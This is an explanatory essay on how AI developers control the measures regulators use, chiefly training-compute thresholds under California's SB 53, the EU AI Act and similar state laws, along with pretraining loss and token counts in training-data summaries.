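# When AI developers define the measures that regulators rely on

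## How a company can control the measure it is judged by

Laws on the most advanced AI systems often apply to a developer (a company that builds AI models), or require it to report to the authorities, when some quantity passes a set level, and in many cases the developer supplies the number. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A hypothetical company uses 9.0 × 10^25 operations on a model's main training run, 0.7 × 10^25 on later refinement, and 0.5 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice material for the new one. If the company counts only training and refinement, the total is 9.7 × 10^25 and the law does not cover the model. Counting the practice material as well raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26, and the company must then publish a report on the model and tell the state about dangerous incidents.

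Both counts are honest. The relevant definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, lists the original training run, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other material modifications". It does not list practice material from another model, and a lawyer could argue for or against including it.

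### Four points of control

A measure is self-defined if the regulated company controls the quantity, the counting rule, the measurement or the judgement that a threshold is met. These are separate powers. Whoever chooses the quantity decides what to measure, such as computing power rather than the number of users. The counting rule specifies what the figure includes and excludes, which is why the invented company's two totals differ. Taking the measurement requires access to the machines and the records. Finally, someone must decide whether the result crosses the threshold. This can require judgement even when nobody disputes the result, because some thresholds are written in words rather than as a number.

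SB 53 gives a company some control over whether the act covers its model, and far more over whether the model is judged dangerous. The legislature chose the quantity that determines coverage and wrote most of the rule for counting it. The company keeps the records, calculates the total and concludes whether it exceeds the threshold, and the act does not list the total among the things to be published. To assess danger, the act requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose which abilities matter, design the tests, run them and decide what the results mean. Training compute, tokens, benchmark scores, company risk tiers, incident reports and the safety records of self-driving cars differ in which of these four powers the company holds, and a remedy that works for one measure may do nothing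 for another.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. Engineers use a similar abbreviation for a computer's speed, but here it always refers to a total number of operations. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A token is a chunk of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A frontier framework is a developer's statement of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. An incident report is a notice to a public authority that a type of event defined in law has happened.

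### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets had fared worst. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, commented on this in July 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (Goodhart, 2006) repeats his remark that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

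The blog post *Goodhart’s law* (2018) reproduces a first-person account in which Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The version most people know, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is Marilyn Strathern's from 1997 and is blunter than the original. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two things, such as money and inflation, which tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. In AI regulation, the corresponding relationship might be the one between training compute and danger. Goodhart also says that authorities that have set a target want to show success, so they may be reluctant to intervene when they notice someone manipulating the result.

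According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, the psychologist Donald Campbell described this problem before Goodhart did. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. The scores became a poor measure of what the children knew, which is the sort of breakdown Goodhart meant. The teaching also got worse, and Campbell's law adds this second harm. A developer that trained a model towards one safety test could likewise make the score less meaningful and give less attention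 to risks outside the test.

### Three ways a measure fails

A company can change the thing being measured to suit the measure. Around 1970, the British authorities had great faith in rules that made banks hold a certain proportion of liquid assets, meaning assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains why this was a mistake. Commercial bills, a form of short-term tradable debt, counted as liquid, while ordinary bank advances did not. By changing its interest rates, a bank could lead customers to borrow through bills, which created the liquid assets that the rule required. The bank could then meet the rule with accurate figures and without having to lend less.

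An AI developer could similarly stop a training run just short of a legal threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry companies might do this under SB 53, or might arrange their business to stay under the act's $500 million revenue threshold. It gives no example of a company doing either. The act counts the revenue of affiliated companies as part of the developer's own, which rules out the simplest way of splitting a business to stay under the threshold.

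A company can also leave the model unchanged and interpret the counting rule in its own favour, as the invented developer does if it leaves out the practice material. In another of Campbell's examples, American police forces under pressure to reduce crime did something similar by recording offences as less serious ones. It can be hard to tell a generous interpretation from a false record, because whether an offence is a theft or a burglary is sometimes a matter of opinion and sometimes clear.

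Finally, a company may report a false figure. SB 53 addresses this problem most directly, by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reads an unclear rule in its own favour will often qualify for that exemption, and one that designs a model to sit below a threshold makes no false statement by doing so. An inspector with access to the records can catch a false figure, and a tighter rule can address a favourable reading. If the company has built the model to fit the measure, neither remedy helps much, and the regulator probably needs to measure something else.

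### How a measure misleads without bad intent

A measure can fail even when nobody is trying to game it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, and only the one they call adversarial involves gaming. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises all four.

Their "regressional" mechanism requires only an imperfect measure and a choice based on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that picks its players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but ability also depends on other things, so the tallest candidates will usually be worse players than their height suggests. The error is easy to calculate when a test score is the sum of ability and luck, which are independent and each follow a bell curve. If someone scores *s* points above average, the best estimate of their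 ability is *s* × *A* / (*A* + *L*) points above average, where *A* is the variance of ability (how widely it is spread) and *L* is the variance of luck. If the two variances are equal, someone who scores 10 points above average has an estimated ability only 5 points above average.

A developer that tests twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score will tend to publish a score that overstates the model's performance, even if it ran each test carefully. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can adjust for it. That is mathematically correct, but to make the adjustment, a regulator would have to learn from the developer how many versions it tested and how much the scores vary between runs.

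"Extremal" failure occurs when the relationship between a measure and its goal holds over the ordinary range but changes at the extremes. It is harder to foresee because it doesn't show up in ordinary cases. A test that separated dangerous from harmless models two years ago may be of little use to a regulator judging a much stronger model. "Causal" failure occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but neither causes the other. Careful companies may well write long frontier frameworks, but legally requiring a careless company to write one won't necessarily make it careful. Manheim concludes that some failure of this sort is unavoidable, given the nature of metrics. A misleading figure alone is therefore weak evidence that a company has behaved badly.

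### Why regulators accept company measures

Regulators rely on companies' figures mainly because the companies have the information. In 1969 the British Treasury wanted to know how much overdraft lending the banks had promised but customers had not yet drawn. Neither the Treasury nor the Bank of England knew, Goodhart recalls in *Competition and Credit Control*, so they had to ask the banks. The heads of the big banks answered that the statistics would be worthless as an early indicator. They also suspected that officials who had the statistics would soon try to control the total, and Goodhart thinks they were right. AI developers are in a similar position to those banks, because they hold the records of training runs and the unreleased models, and employ most of the people who understand them.

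*Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for building a law around the fact that developers hold much of the technical expertise. It describes SB 53 as trusting developers to design their own risk management for that reason, while giving public bodies the job of verifying what developers claim. One of the report's writers has since moved to the developer Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves are some evidence that developers hold the expertise, but also a reason to read the argument with a little care.

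The other reason is speed, since a company can replace an outdated test in weeks, while a test written into a statute stays until the legislature changes it. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in poor policies if they act early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. To keep its own definitions current, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers that the act covers. The department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model falls within the definition.

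These are good reasons, but they have limits. Fast-changing methods are a reason to keep tests out of the statute. They don't show that the company, rather than a public agency, should choose the next test. In SB 53, the legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and called for reporting that is "standardized, and objective". Yet the act lets each large developer define its own danger thresholds, so two companies can both comply fully and publish results that nobody can compare. The argument that companies have the expertise is stronger, at least while governments lack the staff and access to do the measuring themselves.

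### Four laws in outline

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many tasks, cover any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. All these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to comply for models already on the market by then.

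California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. "Large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a frontier framework, follow it and review it yearly. They must summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The section that sets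 the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, mentions only large developers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The text from the New York State Senate (2026) closely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and much the same publication requirements, but gives the state more control. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. A large developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-risk summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office, naming their main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. The office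 can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million that Brookings reported for the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act uses the same definition of a frontier model as California and New York, including the same list of what counts as training. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers must begin reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency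 management agency and attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also publish and follow a frontier framework and have a yearly audit by an outside party.

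## Training compute and the EU's 10^25 threshold

European lawmakers chose training compute to determine which models fall into the AI Act's strictest class, and officials have since written a detailed rule for counting it. The company developing the model still does the counting, often before anyone else knows the model exists.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before training is finished, so the act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel.

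The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the presumption. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. Companies allocate computing power to large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before a run starts. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for as long as the model exists, because any later training counts towards the same model. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by releasing a model just below it and then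 continuing to train it under a new name.

The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and describe the method. The provider can argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, does not belong in the class. It must supply evidence for this argument and cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

A provider that estimates its model's training compute to be below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission. The Commission can ask for the model's technical documentation, but the act exempts providers of most open-source models below the threshold from drawing it up. For those models, a low estimate also leaves officials with less documentation for checking that estimate.

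### Two ways to calculate the total

The hardware-based method calculates training compute as *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the length of the run in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend some of the run waiting for data and for one another.

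Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 32 days, or 2,764,800 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. At full speed the run would use 2.73 × 10^25 FLOP. It would use 1.09 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and 9.6 × 10^24 at 35%. The total passes 10^25, and the model is presumed to be in the strictest class, when utilisation is above about 36.6%.

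An outsider might learn the number of chips from a supplier and the length of the run from the electricity bill, but utilisation comes from the company's own logs. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its sample calculations, which would put this run above the threshold, at 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that measures and reports 35% would fall below the threshold without having done anything wrong.

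The architecture-based method counts the arithmetic needed to train the model, regardless of the chips used. For many large language models, training compute is *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four to work out how to correct the parameters (the backward pass). A model with 200 billion parameters therefore takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 8 trillion tokens, and 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 9.1 trillion.

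The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate their compute.

The two methods can be used to check each other, though their results may differ for a legitimate reason. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about two operations to the usual six per parameter per token, or a third more arithmetic. The Commission lets providers leave out these repeated calculations. A company whose chips run at 40% of their peak speed could therefore properly enter 35% in the formula if the other five percentage points were repeated calculations.

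### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a provider reports 9.6 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on the other side of the threshold and still be within the permitted error.

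The Commission gives no special rule for estimates in this band, such as using the top of the range or notifying whenever the range includes 10^25. It asks whether "the estimated value" meets the threshold, which suggests that providers should use their central estimate. But it also expects notice before training ends if the provider can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. Lawyers could disagree about whether this covers an estimate of 9.6 × 10^24, with the more cautious advising notice.

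A company that calculates a total of 1.2 × 10^25 cannot use the margin to report 30% less, because the lower figure would not be its best judgement. Providers must also document their assumptions, method and uncertainty, which investigators could examine. But if a company chooses the lower of two defensible utilisation figures, its records will look much the same whether or not it really expected that figure.

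### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Several of the Commission's exceptions concern models that help to train other models. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In reinforcement learning, a "reward model" may grade the answers of the model being trained. Developers also use models to generate training material, known as synthetic data.

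*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed a stricter standard with seven principles. The standard would count everything a developer spends on a project on the way to the finished system. It would exempt open resources that already existed, and work that serves only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the data. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. The law would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a company can trade one for the other. For example, it can avoid using compute by paying people to write data instead of generating the data with a model, which is cheaper but takes a lot of compute. Regulators would regularly update both the thresholds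 and the accounting standard.

| Does this compute count? | European Commission, final guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including samples the developer rejects | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No, if it was already open and free; perhaps yes for the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a teacher model | No | Yes |
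| Training a reward model | No | Yes, as part of the project |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |
| Research that yields only lessons for people | No | Unclear; the developer should explain its choice |
| Safety testing | No | No, if it only reduces risk |

Whether a student model's total includes its teacher's training compute probably matters most. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher and 8 × 10^24 to train a student, including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs. Counted alone, the student is below the EU threshold, although the project used 5.8 times the threshold amount.

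Casper and colleagues supported the Commission's draft guidelines because, on their reading, the draft counted the compute used to train teacher models. The final version leaves it out. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but it gives no reason for excluding teachers. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that counting teachers would put every small model with a large teacher into the strictest class, even one small enough to run on a phone, and the act already covers the teacher if the company puts it on the market.

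The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others. Using an unreleased teacher model to train a commercial student model might qualify, but the Commission's guidelines do not make this clear.

Casper and colleagues describe only one real case of a misleading count, and it concerns money. The Chinese developer DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling a more powerful one, R1, and the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute spent on R1. The case is good evidence that a narrow count can mislead people. But the figure circulated in the press rather than in a legal filing, so it does not indicate that any company has used distillation to stay under a legal threshold.

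The Commission is clearer than California about synthetic data. In Europe, the hypothetical developer whose Californian total depended on practice material from an older model would have to count the compute used to generate that material, unless the material was publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Epoch AI puts the compute for synthetic data at about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for the model phi-4, though it calls that an extreme case.

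A developer could exclude this compute from its total by publishing the data, but that would also give the data to competitors. Casper and colleagues worry about a similar tactic, in which a developer openly releases a half-finished model and then builds on it. They suggest that regulators could still count the compute used for anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the project began.

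The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train a reward model, which grades another model's answers. It doesn't mention the compute used to run the reward model, which probably counts under the general rule. Neither amount is trivial, since a lab may have a reward model grade millions of answers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

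The Commission excludes exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data from the training compute total, because they improve the model only through what people learn from them. It does not mention cases where a main training run goes wrong halfway and engineers return to an earlier saved copy. Since the discarded training does not affect the final parameters, a developer could leave it out with some confidence. Casper and colleagues oppose leaving out such discarded branches, arguing that a developer could then omit a substantial part of its work.

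In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, issued a brief on measuring compute. Casper and colleagues agree with the brief about open resources and estimates, but say its rule would let developers leave out the compute used to train teacher models. The Commission consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and its final rule on teacher models is closer to the Forum's brief than the draft was. The timing does not establish that lobbying caused the change.

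After the consultation, the Commission also raised a separate, lower threshold, above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose, to 10^23 FLOP. It explained that several of the smaller models it had first used as reference points came from academic groups and non-profits, and it did not think those models were representative of what the act should cover.

### Models that another company modifies

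Many companies further train models that others have built. The Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties for that class and must notify the Commission.

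One company's private training compute figure can therefore set another company's limit. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider, while one that doesn't know has to stop at 3.3 × 10^24, a sixth as much.

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Much smaller ones can also have large effects. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model, which raised the model's score on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this took a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model. A company that did the same to another developer's model would stay well below the one-third threshold. The Commission calls its test indicative,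 so it could still decide that the change was significant, but the company would have little reason to come forward.

### The 10^26 threshold in American laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold ten times higher than the EU's. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold after a little over 29 days and the American one after about 293 days. The hypothetical developer who could honestly calculate one total above California's threshold and another below it would be far above the EU threshold with either total.

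The American definition has no equivalent of the Commission's list of exceptions, so a developer in California has to settle more questions itself. In Europe, a company can contest the presumption that the threshold creates, and the Commission can apply the rules to models below it. In the two American laws, by contrast, the compute total is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below the threshold is not covered, even if it is as capable as one above it.

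### Does compute track capability?

These counting rules are justified only if compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. In a 2024 paper that Casper and colleagues quote, Heim and Koessler argued that compute correlates with capabilities and risks, that companies can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. Outside verification is partly theoretical for now, since an outsider needs the company's records, a rough estimate from public facts or, in future, counters built into the chips.

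Epoch AI set out the case against the threshold in a 2025 essay written with the policy newsletter of Google DeepMind, a company that the AI Act regulates. When lawmakers drafted the act, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) took 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers have since come to rely on later training that teaches a model to reason through problems step by step. The essay compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on difficult mathematics problems, up from 50%. The essay estimates that the added training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so it would barely raise the total that the threshold measures.

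Part of that gain came from running o1 for longer before it answers. The EU's count has a second weakness here, because it covers compute used before a model's deployment but not compute used to answer questions. It also leaves out the effect of tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes a general model a much better programmer by giving it access to other software, without further training. According to the essay, distillation, synthetic data and reward models are also often not counted, although the EU does include synthetic data.

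These are good objections to using compute as a measure of how dangerous a model is. They apply less to the act's more modest use of compute, which is mostly to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The essay accepts this, granting that companies allocate compute before training, that auditors can check it afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most compute. The European total also includes the growing amount of compute used for reasoning training, though it gives that compute the same weight as any other.

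Another problem with a fixed threshold is that developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on a set of fairly easy tests. They found that better data made compute 12 times as effective over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as effective. If the two gains multiply, one FLOP in 2025 was as effective as about 44 in 2019. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the figure may not hold for models of the size the act is concerned with.

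Gains of this kind are a reason to lower the threshold, since a model can stay below it and still match one that was above it a few years earlier. The act's definition of "high-impact" is a reason to raise it, because the term means level with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this standard will move over time. As the leading developers use more compute, 10^25 will cover more and more models that are far from the most advanced, and their providers will have to argue case by case that these models should be exempt. The Commission can adjust the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks or other indicators to it. A single number can't account for both the efficiency gains and the moving standard, so the choice of indicators probably matters more than the choice of a new compute threshold.

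### OpenAI's alternative: pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, perplexity, which developers would use to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). The paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also includes OpenAI's own record of the measure. The proposal concerns limits that companies would set for themselves to control the pace of development, and would not change the EU's threshold. But it addresses the same question of which number should trigger extra caution.

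During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures.

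In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Each model's loss was measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. With two straight lines fitted to the data, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

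METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report. The report adds that two general indexes of model capability show no matching break. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which affects the indexes but not the loss.

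The bend in the curve may also just reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a new model in about March 2026 then combined the research from that period. On this account, a line through a few months of the steep section would be a poor guide to the future. This explanation seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, but we can't tell which is right from one company's record.

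Others doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens changes the loss even if the model is no better at predicting the text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

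Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a basis for rules. When developers find a more efficient way to train, loss improves while compute stays the same or falls, so a limit on loss would still take effect. But loss covers only pretraining. OpenAI's record shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Compute at least includes the reinforcement learning that accounts for much of that gap, even if it gives that training too little weight.

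Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss. The analysis covers reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, especially since developers under a cap would work harder on everything it doesn't limit.

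Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, makes that objection too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. This is close to the original form of Goodhart's law, since loss has been a steady guide to progress while nobody was trying to limit it, and a limit could make it less reliable.

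The EU chose training compute as a measure and wrote the rule for counting it, while the company supplies the measurement. OpenAI made more of the choices for its loss record, selecting the quantity, the sample of code, the models to include and when to publish. Nobody outside can repeat the measurement because the sample is private. Keeping it private is sound practice, since a model that has seen the test text in training will predict it too well. Anthropic used different data, so the two companies' loss curves are not comparable. To make loss one of the indicators under Article 51, the Commission would need its own sample of text, a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer and a way to keep the sample from the developers whose models it tests.

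## Tokens in training-data summaries and usage bills

Changing the tokenizer can distort a loss figure, as well as any rule or price stated in tokens. The EU asks developers to report the size of their training text in tokens, and most developers that sell access to their models charge by the token. In both cases, the company that reports the token count also designed the tokenizer that determines it.

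Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding. It starts with a large sample of text, cut into single characters. A program finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, say *t* and *h*, and adds *th* to the vocabulary. In a later round it might join *th* and *e*. After many thousands of rounds, common words are single tokens and rare words still consist of several. The developer chooses the sample and the number of rounds. If the sample is mostly English, the program builds long English pieces and cuts text in other languages into more tokens.

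### The EU's training-data template

Even providers of open-source models must publish the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. For each type of data, the provider ticks one of three size ranges.

| Type of data | Smallest range | Middle range | Largest range |
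|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The figure is the provider's own estimate of the data left after filtering, and it may leave out datasets that keep changing. Providers can use a different unit for text. They can explain how they split text into tokens, but only in an optional comments box.

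Suppose two companies train on the same 36 trillion characters of text. One company's tokens average four characters, so it has 9 trillion tokens and ticks the middle range. The other's average three characters, so it has 12 trillion and ticks the largest. The difference in token length affects the answer only near a boundary, though, because the ranges are so wide that the top of the middle one is 10,000 times the bottom.

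OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the range "More than 10 trillion tokens" and does not describe the tokenizer. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range. According to the comparison site *EU AI Act*, Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's for Muse Spark do too, while Microsoft's Phi-4 models are in the middle range. Readers can tell that the leading developers' datasets are all very large, but can't rank them. They also can't estimate training compute from the range, because it has no upper limit and doesn't show how many times the model went through the data.

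The Commission kept the ranges broad to protect trade secrets. It wants the summary mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and the sources of the data matter more to them than the total. Providers also have to measure their sources, because they must name every "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. The template forbids splitting a dataset to get under 3%, but it doesn't specify the unit for calculating the share. If a Polish dataset makes up 2.8% of the characters, and Polish needs 1.5 times as many tokens per character as the rest, the dataset makes up 4.1% of the tokens, so the provider would have to name it only if the share were calculated in tokens.

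Developers filling in the template are also supposed to list the internet domains that supplied the most scraped content, in most cases the top 10%. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". This omission probably hurts publishers more than any uncertainty about tokens, because they can't tell from such a description whether OpenAI used their sites.

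### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the published summaries using a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The method breaks the template into 242 small questions, such as whether the provider gives a contact. An evaluator awards zero, half a point or a full point for each question, then multiplies this by a weight for the question's importance. Questions about clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency score, and questions about accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness score. Both scores become letter grades from A+ to F.

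The lab treats optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more. A provider can therefore comply with the law and still lose marks, so a poor grade is not proof of a breach. The lab also relies only on the documents, so it can see that a provider has ticked a range but not whether the range is correct.

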